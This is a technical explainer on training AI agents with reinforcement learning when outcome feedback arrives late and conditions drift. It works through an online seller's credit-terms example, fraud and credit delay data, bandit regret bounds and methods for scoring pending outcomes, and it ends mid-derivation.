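# Training AI agents on real outcomes when the feedback arrives after the world has changed

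## What outcome-based training is and what late feedback changes

Outcome-based training improves an AI agent by scoring the results of its actions, such as whether a borrower repaid, a forecast came true or a programmer kept the agent's edit. An agent here means a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps by looking things up, calling tools or dealing with people. The training method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

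A score of this kind is available only after a *delay*, the time between an action and when its outcome becomes known. The delay ranges from seconds for a software test to years for a loan, and conditions can change in the meantime. *Drift* is change over time in the conditions an agent faces, and a *regime* is a period during which they stay roughly constant. If a regime ends while results are still outstanding, those results describe the old regime, and training on them can fit the agent to conditions that no longer hold.

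### Agents, trajectories and one training update

An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has seen so far into a probability for each possible next action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. In a language model the weights determine the policy, so changing the weights changes the behaviour. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one complete run through a task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives 10 to more than 100 turns as the usual range for agents. In one software-repair set-up it cites, trajectories averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

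An *outcome reward* is a training score computed from the final result of an agent's actions, not from the steps taken. The software company Cursor trains its coding model on something close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into reward signals and reports, among other measures, how often the agent's edits persist in the codebase.

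What does the trainer do with such scores? Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set out the common recipe before adding step-level scores of their own. The agent attempts the same task $N$ times, and attempt $i$ receives reward $R_i$. The trainer subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

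The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's *advantage*. The trainer then moves the weights $\theta$ a small way in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

which makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. This is a policy-gradient update. (Working versions also limit how far one update can move the policy.) *SAPO* (2026) describes the group comparison as a frequent choice in recent agent training; one attraction is that the group mean does the job of a second network that would otherwise have to predict rewards.

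Suppose an agent tries to repair a program four times and the tests pass once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four attempts had passed, every advantage would be zero and the update would change nothing.

The recipe assumes that the agent can attempt the same task several times. This is possible in a simulator, and also in forecasting, where making four forecasts of tomorrow's temperature doesn't affect the weather. But a real customer gets only one offer, so a trainer who uses real transactions has to compare results across similar customers. Some of the difference in reward then comes from differences between the customers.

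### The running example: credit terms for online orders

An online seller receives 1,000 orders a day. For each one an agent looks up the customer's history, checks the delivery address and offers either lenient or strict credit. An order that the customer repays earns 10, and an unpaid one loses 90. Strict terms put some customers off, so the seller keeps only 60% of sales under them. If $k$ is the share of sales kept and $d$ the share of those that default, profit per incoming order is

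$$k\,[\,10(1-d) - 90d\,] = k\,(10 - 100d).$$

There are two regimes, a calm one and a fraud attack.

| Regime | Default, lenient | Default, strict | Profit per order, lenient | Profit per order, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5% | 2% | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Fraud attack | 12% | 3% | −2.0 | 4.2 |

Lenient terms are only slightly better than strict ones in calm conditions. If the default rate under strict terms stays at 2%, lenient terms lose their advantage once their own default rate passes 5.2%. Always making the wrong choice costs the seller 200 a day in calm conditions, but 6,200 a day during an attack.

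The seller waits 60 days to learn whether a customer has paid, so at any time up to 60,000 orders have *pending outcomes*, results that will become known but are not known yet. If the attack begins on day 100, then on day 130 the trainer is still receiving results for orders from day 70, during the calm period, and these favour lenient terms. The first results from the attack arrive on day 160.

Late outcomes, rather than a lack of data, slow the trainer down. Single outcomes are noisy, and with orders split evenly between the two terms, the seller would need roughly 61,000 orders on each side, or four months of trade, before the calm gap of 0.2 reached two standard errors, a usual threshold for telling a difference from chance. The attack gap of 6.2 needs only about 130 orders on each side, or some six hours of trade. If outcomes were immediate, the seller would have strong evidence of the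 attack on the day it began.

An agent that keeps offering lenient terms throughout the attack, while checking histories and addresses as carefully as before, is also a simple example of *misgeneralization*. An agent misgeneralizes when, under new conditions, it competently pursues a rule or goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### Sparse, late, stale and lagged

Two terms cause much of the confusion here. In the classic literature, "delayed reward" usually refers to a delay measured in steps, not calendar time. "Staleness" in current papers on language-model training usually refers to the age of the policy, regardless of whether the world has changed. The seller's problem on day 130 is different from both, because the world changed before the feedback arrived.

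A *sparse reward* is one score for many steps. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the environment returns a single reward when the episode ends and every token in the trajectory shares the same advantage. As Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues' 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar problem under delayed reward, where an agent may take a long sequence of actions before it reaches a state that gives a reward. This delay is counted in steps rather than time. A chess program that plays itself may get its only reward after eighty moves, played in half a second.

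A *late reward* is one that arrives long after the action in calendar time, even if there was only one action. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment for forecasting agents in which the delay is short. At 20:00 each day the agent searches the web and gives probabilities for events due to resolve the next day, and the system stores each trajectory with its reward left blank. At 20:30 the following evening the system retrieves the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the policy. It does not score questions whose source has not yet published a usable result. Successive rounds improved accuracy and calibration across three open models, so a reward that comes a day late can still train an agent. If the world stayed the same, a longer delay would postpone what the agent learns but would not make it wrong.

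*Reward staleness* is the error from using a reward that describes a past regime to train for the present one. Write $V_t(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the conditions of time $t$. With a delay of $D$, training at time $t$ uses results from time $t-D$, so it increases $V_{t-D}(\pi)$. The seller cares about $V_t(\pi)$, and even more about the weeks after $t$, when the updated agent will be making offers. On day 130, the old results overstate the value of lenient terms by 7.0 per order and of strict terms by 0.6. This difference is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two. If the attack had cost both kinds of terms 3.0 per order, the seller would have earned less, but the old rule would still have been correct.

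Rewards can become outdated even when they arrive on time. In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots that received a reward at every step, and changed the friction and joint damping halfway through. The agents learned partly from stored experience, all of which came from the old physics at the moment of change. A standard method replays the experiences that the agent predicts worst, and after a change these are often the obsolete ones. The team's own method favours old experience that the change has affected least. Under the largest change, which was deliberately extreme, a running robot scored 5,204 with the standard method after another 100,000 steps and 9,856 with the team's method. Under a mild change the scores were 10,267 and 11,790, and with no change both methods scored about 11,800 to 11,900.

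*Policy lag* is the difference between the version of the agent that acted and the version now being updated. It arises because large training systems keep generating trajectories while the weights change. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, define it exactly. If version $v_t$ of the policy produced token $t$ and the trainer uses the trajectory at version $j$, that token's lag is $j - v_t$, and the trajectory's lag is the average over its $T$ tokens:

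$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j - v_t).$$

Part of the lag builds up while the agent is generating a trajectory, and the rest while the finished trajectory waits in a queue. In Li and colleagues' experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, admitting trajectories with more lag slowed early learning, most visibly when the limit was eight versions. *GAC* (2026) tested lags of 8, 16 and 32 optimisation steps and found training increasingly unstable. Li and colleagues' main experiments used mathematics problems, whose answers do not change, so drift did not contribute to any harm the lag caused there.

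Conversely, a seller who froze the agent for 60 days would have no policy lag but full reward staleness. With frequent updates, both problems occur together. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can ship a new version of its model as often as every five hours, with little lag because users respond within an hour. If feedback took 60 days, an agent updated at that pace would go through 288 versions between making an offer and learning from it, far more than either lag experiment tested.

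Lag between the old and new versions of the agent is easier to correct than change in the world. The trainer can compute how likely each version was to take a given action, and importance weighting uses the ratio of those probabilities to correct the update. The trainer can't compute a similar ratio for the world, because on day 130 nobody yet knows how often a lenient order placed that day will default.

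### Kinds of drift

Let $x$ stand for the situation as the agent sees it, $a$ for its action and $y$ for the outcome. *Covariate drift* changes the mix of situations, $P(x)$, but not the chance of each outcome given the situation and action, $P(y \mid x, a)$. *Concept drift* changes $P(y \mid x, a)$, for example when the same order on the same terms starts to default more often. Strict definitions, such as those in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, also hold $P(x)$ fixed under concept drift, though in practice both usually change together.

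Whether old outcomes are still worth learning from depends on the kind of drift. Under covariate drift, each late result is still accurate for its kind of order, but the trainer has too many results for some kinds and too few for others. Under concept drift, the results are no longer accurate, and collecting more of them only makes the trainer more confident in the wrong rule.

Whether a change is concept drift or covariate drift depends on what the agent can see. In the running example, the fraudsters' orders look like everyone else's, so the attack is concept drift. If the fraudsters all used new accounts, and new accounts had always defaulted at the same high rate, an agent that could see account age would face only covariate drift. It might already respond correctly.

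A *shift in base rates*, also called prior or label shift, changes how common each outcome is, $P(y)$, while the situations that go with each outcome, $P(x \mid y)$, stay the same. For example, more customers default, but defaulters place the same kinds of orders as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default for a given order are the overall odds multiplied by how many times as common such orders are among defaulters as among payers. If a type of order is twice as common among defaulters, its risk of default is 9.5% when the overall rate is 5%, and 21.4% when the overall rate is 12%. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example in which a pandemic raises the chance that a patient with given symptoms has the disease. For an agent choosing terms, a shift in base rates usually acts as a form of concept drift, since the same order has become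 riskier.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use the fact that a fixed classifier's recall (the share of bad cases it catches) and specificity (the share of good cases it passes) do not depend on how common bad cases are. You can recognize a pure base-rate shift by the fact that these two measures hold steady while accuracy and precision change. The classifier still separates good orders from bad as well as before, but the right cut-off for acting on its scores has changed.

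Two kinds of drift can hide each other when the mix of borrowers changes and the risk of similar borrowers changes too. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compares Fannie Mae loans from 2006 and 2010, before and after the financial crisis. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, defaults fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. Lenders had become stricter, and the low-score borrowers who still got loans were stronger in other respects. A model trained on the 2006 loans took those other features into account and predicted 2.4% for the 2010 group. The change in mix alone would therefore have lowered defaults further than they fell, so borrowers with the same recorded features had become somewhat riskier. This second conclusion is less certain, because part of the 0.37-point gap between predicted and actual defaults could be model error. Both authors work at the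 vendor Stratyfy, but the loan data are public and others can repeat the comparison.

### Why fraud and credit, and where the comparison is weak

Fraud teams and lenders have had to deal with late outcomes and changing behaviour together. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues worked with an industrial partner on more than 75 million card transactions from three years. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and the other transactions have no label until a cardholder complains or enough time passes that the system counts them as genuine. Fraud research calls this delay *verification latency*, and the team describes it as harmful when concept drift occurs. The length of the delay varies widely. In one system that *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured, the issuer had blocked 30% of compromised cards within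 a day of the first fraud, whereas *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay for loans at 12 to 36 months. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com describe fraudsters who modify a blocked attack until it gets through, so that detection systems face concept drift almost constantly. They also describe *hidden outcomes*, which never appear because of the model's decision. For example, once the system blocks an order, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

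The comparison with fraud classifiers weakens as an agent makes more decisions. A fraud classifier makes one decision about each transaction, while an agent makes many, and its earlier choices alter what it later sees. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated wholesale business that an agent runs for 90 days, with one score at the end. When the agent runs out of a product, the sales log omits the customers who left, so demand looks lower than it was. In some versions, restaurants that receive short deliveries cut their orders over the following weeks, by two-thirds after three weeks of 10% shortfalls. An agent could easily mistake the falling orders for a sign of weak demand. Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule that keeps no notes. Fraud models also affect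 their own data, because they block orders and fraudsters react to them, but to a lesser degree. Experience with fraud models is therefore most relevant to an agent whose work ends in a single offer, like the seller's, and much less relevant to one that manages stock for a quarter.

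## Measuring the delay against the speed of change

A 60-day delay does little harm if conditions change every ten years, but a lot if they change every two months. The useful measure is therefore the delay divided by the length of a regime, the time between changes. A team can estimate both from its own records before training, though it will usually know the delay much better than the regime length.

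### Drawing a delay curve

A *delay curve* plots $F(d)$, the share of outcomes that arrive within $d$ days of the action. To draw one, we record how many days each outcome took to arrive for all the actions from one period, such as a single month's payments.

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from the payments company Ant International. It looks back from 26 October 2026 at payments made in April and May and measures how long fraud reports took to arrive. The reports include chargebacks, in which a bank returns the money for a payment that the cardholder disputes.

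| Month of payment | Known by day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 120 | Days until 95% known | Days until 99% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 67.2% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 97.9% | 99 | 148 |
| May | 64.1% | 86.1% | 94.3% | 98.7% | 92 | 124 |

The point on the curve that counts as "the delay" depends on the size of the change a team wants to detect. A fraud wave as large as the seller's attack would probably be visible in the first month's reports. Detecting a small difference between two policies requires nearly complete results, which here take three months or more.

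A curve drawn from recent payments looks too steep. If a payment is 60 days old, any report about it took 60 days or less, so a curve drawn only from the reports received so far reaches 100% at day 60. The true figure at Ant is about 86%. The table has a milder version of this error, because the team left out reports still to come and a payment made on 31 May was only 148 days old when they looked. This may partly explain why April, whose reports had an extra month to arrive, has the longer tail.

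Good and bad outcomes also need separate curves. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model at the French banking group BPCE that scores the fraud risk of each account number a customer adds for transfers. Most fraudulent accounts are discovered within days, but the bank waits 30 days before labeling an account genuine. Ten days after a group of accounts is added, nearly every known outcome is therefore fraud, and a trainer who relied only on those outcomes would think almost every account was fraudulent.

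For a trainer, the delay that matters runs from the action to the first decision by an agent that has learned from it, so it continues after the label arrives. In the monthly retraining that Amekoe and colleagues describe, the bank has September's labels by the end of October and updates the model in early November. An account added on 1 September first affects the model two months later, even though its label arrived within 30 days. Regulated firms then add checks before release, and Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, estimates that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer, including these checks. The seller loses 6,200 for every day of wrong terms during an attack, so ten days of release checks would cost another 62,000.

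### How long outcomes take in fraud and credit

Published delays for card fraud range from hours to half a year, mostly because researchers measure the delay to different events. The issuer in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Those figures reflect how fast investigators work through alerts. Other frauds raise no alert, and the cardholder reports them weeks later.

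Confirmed labels take longer to arrive. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a Mastercard paper, puts the usual wait at one to six months because of investigations, customer disputes and chargeback periods. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) treats labels at Microsoft's online shop as final after 12 weeks. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) reports waits of several weeks or even months for models at Meta that predict nonpayment, and warns that the pattern being learned may drift significantly in the meantime.

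Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, so the delay has a known upper limit, as Tax and colleagues point out. Solozobov says payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model, and notes that this custom has no known error rate. Ant's figures allow a rough check, since the company had received 98.3% of the fraud reports in its April and May data by day 120.

Loans take longer because a borrower needs time to fall behind. *A two-stage model for dealing with temporal degradation of credit scoring* (2014) uses data from a Brazilian lender that counted a customer as bad if a payment was 60 or more days late in the first year. Under that rule, the lender can identify a bad loan within a few months but must wait the full year to confirm a good one. Many lenders use 90 days instead, which delays the identification of each default by another month.

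Corporate fraud is an extreme case. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) uses records in which regulators declared only 30% of cases in the year the fraud took place. It treats a non-fraud label as reliable only after the label has stood for eight years. Few business conditions last that long, so an agent trained on such labels would always be learning about an earlier period.

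### Vintage curves

Lenders use a curve similar to the delay curve. *Vintage Analysis 101*, from the credit bureau Experian, defines a vintage pool as a sample of consumers who took out loans in a specific period, such as a quarter, and whom the analyst follows through the life of each loan. For each vintage, a line plots the share of the pool that has fallen behind on their payments against the age of the loans.

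If a share $p$ of a vintage eventually defaults, and a share $F(d)$ of those defaults is known by age $d$, the height of its curve is

$$V(d) = p\,F(d).$$

A vintage curve ends at the vintage's default rate, not at 100% as a delay curve does, so one chart of vintage curves can supply both parts of the ratio. The shape of an old, completed curve gives the delay, and a gap between two curves at the same age suggests drift.

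A young vintage shows only the product $pF(d)$ of the eventual default rate and the share of defaults reported by day $d$, so a line that starts higher may mean more defaults or the same number reported sooner. Between April and May, the share of Ant's fraud reports known by day 30 fell from 67.2% to 64.1%. If the true fraud rate had stayed the same, a team comparing the two months at day 30 would have seen an apparent fall in fraud of almost 5%.

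Comparing loans at the same age also avoids a problem with portfolio averages, which mix loans of every age. A Federal Reserve note (2024) found that loans from the previous two years were behind most of a rise in American car-loan delinquency. This was partly because loans less than a year old made up around 37% of balances and those from the year before another 27%. But at equal ages, loans from 2022 and 2023 also became delinquent appreciably faster than loans from other years.

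A loan, however, is harder to assign to one regime than a card payment, which is fraudulent or genuine on the day it's made. A loan's outcome depends on conditions throughout its life, and one approved in a calm year can default in the bad year that follows. Each vintage's result therefore reflects a mix of regimes, not just the one in place when the lender approved the loans.

### Estimating how long a regime lasts

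Regime length is harder to measure than delay. One reasonable way is to order completed outcomes by the date of the action and track how much better one action does than the other. For the seller, this is the difference in profit between lenient and strict terms. The overall default rate is a poor substitute because it can double without changing which terms are better. A regime ends each time the better action changes.

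Most records contain few such dates. Suppose the seller finds three changes in three years. The obvious estimate is one per year, but if changes arrive at random at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval for the average regime runs from about 125 days to almost five years. The chance of a change within the next 60 days is

$$1 - e^{-60/L}$$

for an average regime of $L$ days, which gives anything from 3% to 38%. A record with no changes at all is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Three uneventful years are still compatible, at the same level of confidence, with an average regime of only one year.

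Even that calculation assumes that the future resembles the past, and changes in credit have repeatedly been larger than the recent record suggested. In the Federal Reserve's *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates, Accessible Data* (2025), the quarterly delinquency rate from early 2000 to September 2004 stays between 2.86% and 3.63% for American car loans and between 4.40% and 6.03% for credit cards. Extrapolating from those years would have suggested changes of a point or two at most. *Vintage Analysis Recent Findings* (Kent, 2009) reports that for the 2005, 2006 and 2007 mortgage vintages, the share of loans at least 30 days behind approached 10% and exceeded it in two cases, a sharp break from the historical trend.

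The pandemic first misled lenders by making borrowers look safer than they were. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that delinquency on credit cards and car loans fell to all-time lows while government support was flowing. It started to climb in the third quarter of 2021, was back at or above its pre-pandemic level by the first quarter of 2023, and later reached levels not seen since the financial crisis. In the first quarter of 2023, a lender who judged loans by their two-year results would have had complete results only for loans made up to early 2021. Lenders had kept lending in the meantime, and more than 62% of the car loans in default at the time of the Philadelphia Fed's report *Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress* (2026) dated from 2021 to 2023.

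The Philadelphia report cites an analysis in which higher monthly payments, mostly due to higher car prices, account for roughly 40% of the rise in two-year delinquency between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022. A lender knows the monthly payment when it makes the loan, so a model that had already learned the effect of payment size could have predicted that part of the rise, but lenders would have had to wait for outcomes to learn about the rest.

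Fraud calls for extra caution because fraudsters often change tactics in response to a defence that has started to work. The length of past regimes therefore depends partly on the defences used at the time, and a better agent may shorten the next regime.

### Why late outcomes can't track a fast-changing world

*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) shows how short a regime has to be before final outcomes become useless to a simple kind of learner. In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses one of $K$ actions and sees a reward only for the action it chose. Its *regret* is the total reward it misses by not choosing the best available action in each round.

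Suppose every reward arrives $D$ rounds late. If the world never changes, the learner has no feedback for the first $D$ rounds and then gets results steadily, so the delay adds about $D$ rounds of error in total. After an abrupt change, the results that arrive over the next $D$ rounds all come from before the change, which adds about $D$ more rounds of error. If the world changes every $D$ rounds, there are $T/D$ changes in $T$ rounds, and the errors add up to about $T$. The learner can't learn what is best now because every result is obsolete when it arrives.

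Vernade and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For any number of changes $\Gamma$ smaller than $T$, and any learner that uses only final rewards, there is some problem on which its regret is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{T,\ \sqrt{K(\Gamma+1)T} + (\Gamma+1)D\right\}.$$

The proof assumes that the learner knows exactly when each change happens and can start afresh, which is more help than it would have in practice. In a regime of $l$ rounds, the learner must still try the actions to find the best one, which by a standard result adds regret of around $\sqrt{Kl}$ in hard cases. The delay adds around $D$. Summing the regret over $\Gamma + 1$ regimes of equal length, $l = T/(\Gamma+1)$, gives the formula.

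The bound already allows for a learner that knows when the changes happen, so better change detection can't beat it. The team's simulations support this. They gave a learner four actions and 8,000 rounds, changed the best action every 2,000 rounds, and tried delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. With large delays, even the version that knew the change dates kept losing at a steady rate when it had only final rewards. The longest delay was half the time between changes, so the problem appears well before the ratio of the two reaches one.

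For the seller, one switch from calm to attack costs

$$6.2 \times 1{,}000 \times 60 = 372{,}000$$

before the first outcome from the attack arrives. Of this, 120,000 is money lost on lenient orders and 252,000 is what strict terms would have earned. The switch back is cheap. An agent that stays strict for 60 days after the attack ends gives up only 12,000. The bound counts rounds of error, but a seller has to care about the price of each one.

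### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that the learner uses only final rewards. Vernade and colleagues wrote the paper to show that suitable early signals remove the repeated loss. The assumption of a constant delay also matters, because with a curve like Ant's some results from the new regime arrive quickly, and a few of them may be enough to detect a large change.

The lower bound also allows each regime's rewards to differ in any way from earlier ones, so that old results carry no information about the present. In practice, old regimes often return. Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the defences still catch them. In BPCE's data, Amekoe and colleagues found that a model trained only on the first three months did better in March than one repeatedly retrained on the latest three months. They offer recurrence as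 an explanation but did not test it, and one month in one data set is thin evidence. Recurrence also occurred in the simulations of Vernade and colleagues, who warn that an action with a good average so far sometimes became the best one again, which made the plain learner look better than it otherwise would have. When a regime returns, an agent that remembers it doesn't have to learn the right rule from nothing, but it still has to work out which regime it is in.

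Changes may also be gradual. Suppose the default rate under lenient terms climbs by 0.01 percentage points a day while the strict rate stays at 2%. Lenient terms stop being the better choice when their default rate reaches 5.2%. The seller finds out 60 days later, when lenient terms are earning 0.6 less per order than strict ones. The delay costs about 18,000, a twentieth of what the sudden attack costs. Amekoe and colleagues saw something similar in artificial data with a change every 250,000 cases and delays averaging up to 70,000 cases. Delay generally slowed recovery, but the average loss of accuracy was very low where the changes were mild.

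Finally, regret here compares the learner with the best action *at each moment*, which is a demanding standard. Late results can still identify the best single rule to follow throughout, because its average over many regimes may hold steady even as the regimes change. Vernade and colleagues cite earlier work in which the regret that delay adds, measured against the best fixed action, grows only with $\sqrt{DT}$, so it becomes small per round over a long enough run.

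### When a fixed rule beats the latest outcomes

Suppose the seller's two regimes alternate every 60 days. One agent follows the latest outcomes, and assume that it tries the other terms on just enough orders to compare them and reads the averages without error. In calm periods its results come from the last attack, so it offers strict terms and earns 4.8 per order. During attacks its results come from the calm, so it offers lenient terms and loses 2.0. It averages

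$$\frac{4.8 - 2.0}{2} = 1.4.$$

An agent that always chooses strict terms averages $(4.8 + 4.2)/2 = 4.5$, and one that always chooses lenient terms averages 1.5. The agent that follows the evidence does worse than both, because the evidence favors the wrong terms every day.

An agent that always knew the current regime would earn 4.6, only 0.1 more than one that was always strict. An agent that knew the exact 60-day rhythm could also earn 4.6, by doing the opposite of what worked in its latest results. If the regimes lasted exactly 30 days, the results would come from two switches earlier, and the follower would be right every day by accident. Real regimes are rarely so regular. If they are short and irregular enough that old results are right about half the time, the follower averages 3.0, far below the 4.5 from constant strictness.

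Longer regimes help the follower, but slowly. Let $r$ be the delay divided by the regime length, and take $r$ no greater than 1. After each switch the agent is wrong for a share $r$ of the regime, at a cost of 6.2 per order in an attack and 0.2 in the calm, so its average is

$$4.6 - r\,\frac{6.2 + 0.2}{2} = 4.6 - 3.2r.$$

This exceeds 4.5 only when $r$ is below 1/32. With a 60-day delay, following the outcomes would do better than staying strict only if each regime lasted more than 1,920 days, which is over five years.

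The seller's break-even point is so low because its two mistakes have such different prices. Call the cheaper mistake $g$ and the dearer one $G$. With two alternating regimes of equal length, following the latest outcomes beats the better fixed rule only when

$$r < \frac{g}{g+G}.$$

The right-hand side is largest, at 1/2, when both mistakes are equally bad. So in this simple world, late outcomes are worth following only if a regime lasts at least twice as long as the delay, and much longer if one mistake is far worse than the other.

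The calculation overstates how well the follower does, because it leaves out the time needed to gather evidence. A 60-day calm period brings 60,000 orders, about half of what the seller would need to establish that lenient terms are better. A seller who required that much evidence from each calm period before loosening terms would have stayed strict.

The table below is divided at the seller's break-even point and at the general limit of 1/2. The break-even point depends on how much each of the two mistakes costs, so a team should work out its own.

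| Delay ÷ regime length | Regime length if the delay is 60 days | Seller's average from following late outcomes (always strict: 4.5) | Reasonable course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Over 5 years | Above 4.5 | Train on final outcomes and accept a short bad spell after each change |
| 0.03 to 0.5 | 4 months to 5 years | 4.5 down to 3.0 | Follow final outcomes only if the two mistakes cost about the same; otherwise keep to the safer rule until faster evidence supports a change |
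| 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 4 months | 3.0 down to 1.4 | Use final outcomes to choose a rule that does well across regimes, and don't try to track the current one |
| Above 1 | Under 2 months | About 3.0 if regimes are irregular | The same, and look for early signals or a quicker outcome to train on |
| Unknown, no change yet on record | Possibly as short as a third of the record | Not known | Work out the ratio with that shorter length and see whether the choice of rule survives |

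## Scoring outcomes that are still pending or never seen

If a seller waits for final outcomes, its agent learns from orders that are 60 days old. To use newer orders, the trainer has to score some of them before the customers have paid or defaulted, and those scores depend on what the trainer assumes about the missing results.

### Four ways to treat a pending outcome

So far the seller has learned every outcome on day 60. Suppose now that some defaults come to light earlier, for example when a card turns out to be stolen, so that a third of them are visible 20 days after the order. The trainer scores each order at that age, or waits. For orders placed during the attack, the choices look like this:

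| How the trainer treats unresolved orders | Lenient terms appear to earn | Strict terms appear to earn |
|---|---|---|
| Waits until day 60 | −2.0 | 4.2 |
| Drops them, when only defaults have come to light | −90.0 | −54.0 |
| Drops them, when half of the good customers have also paid | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Counts them as good | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Divides the visible defaults by the visible share | −2.0 | 4.2 |

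Waiting gives the right figures, but each day of lenient terms costs another 6,200. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging for video ads at Twitter, where special events and new campaigns keep changing the data.

Dropping the unresolved orders gives accurate scores only if good and bad outcomes arrive at the same pace, which they did not at BPCE. If only defaults are known at day 20, every resolved order is a loss of 90, and strict terms look better only because they bring in fewer sales. They would also look better in calm conditions, when lenient terms are the better choice.

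Counting unresolved orders as good makes both terms look profitable and ranks them in the wrong order. The trainer sees a default rate of 4% under lenient terms and 1% under strict ones, so they appear to earn 6.0 and 5.4. If a share $v$ of defaults is visible, lenient terms appear to earn $10 - 12v$ and strict terms $6 - 1.8v$. The ranking is correct once $v$ exceeds 39%, although both figures are still far too high. In calm conditions, lenient terms rank first for any $v$, as they should. So if the trainer only needs to know which terms are better, waiting a few days longer could be enough.

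The seller can correct for the delay by dividing the visible default rate by the share of defaults visible so far. Here that share is one third, so a visible rate of 4% becomes 12%, and 1% becomes 3%. The estimate is noisier because each visible default counts as three. To detect the attack gap of 6.2 by the two-standard-error test, the seller would need about 420 orders on each side, up from 130, but that is still less than a day's trade. The evidence would arrive 40 days sooner than if the seller waited for complete outcomes, which is worth 248,000 at 6,200 a day.

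This repair works only if the delay curve is stable and the same for both actions. Suppose the attackers' defaults take longer to surface than those of ordinary customers. If less than 13% of them are visible at day 20 and the trainer still divides by a third, lenient terms come out on top again. If only the defaults under lenient terms are slower, the ranking fails once their visible share drops below about 16%. (An error in the other direction is cheap. If defaults surfaced unusually fast in calm conditions, the seller might tighten terms needlessly, at a cost of 0.2 per order.)

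Silence can also carry information of its own. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, measures how much a learner finds out about the label from an average case, including the cases with no result yet. When the chance of seeing the label is the same for every kind of case, this effective coverage is

$$\eta = q + (1-q)\,r,$$

where $q$ is the share of labels that arrive within the window and $r$ is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that silence removes. In the worst cases the number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. If every default showed within 20 days, silence would mean that the customer will pay, $r$ would be 1, and the missing labels would cost nothing. If silence is unrelated to the outcome, $r$ is 0. It can even be negative. Suppose half of the good customers pay within 20 days and no default shows before then. The default risk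 of an order that is still silent rises from 12% to 21%, so the trainer is less sure about it than on the day it came in, and counting it as good is a particularly bad guess.

### One model for whether, another for when

Dividing by a single visible share treats all orders alike. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) makes the correction case by case. The awaited event there is a conversion, such as a purchase, which can come up to a month after someone clicks on an ad. Chapelle fits two models together, one for whether the event (a default, in the seller's case) will ever happen and one for how long it takes.

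Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a case with features $x$ eventually has the event. If it does, the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda(x)$, so the probability that the event is still to come after time $t$ is $\exp(-\lambda(x)t)$.

A case whose event came after a delay $d$ has likelihood

$$p(x)\,\lambda(x)\exp(-\lambda(x)d).$$

A case that is still silent after time $t$ could be silent for two reasons. Either the event will never happen, or it will happen later:

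$$1 - p(x) + p(x)\exp(-\lambda(x)t).$$

Taking logarithms and adding up over all cases gives the quantity that training maximises:

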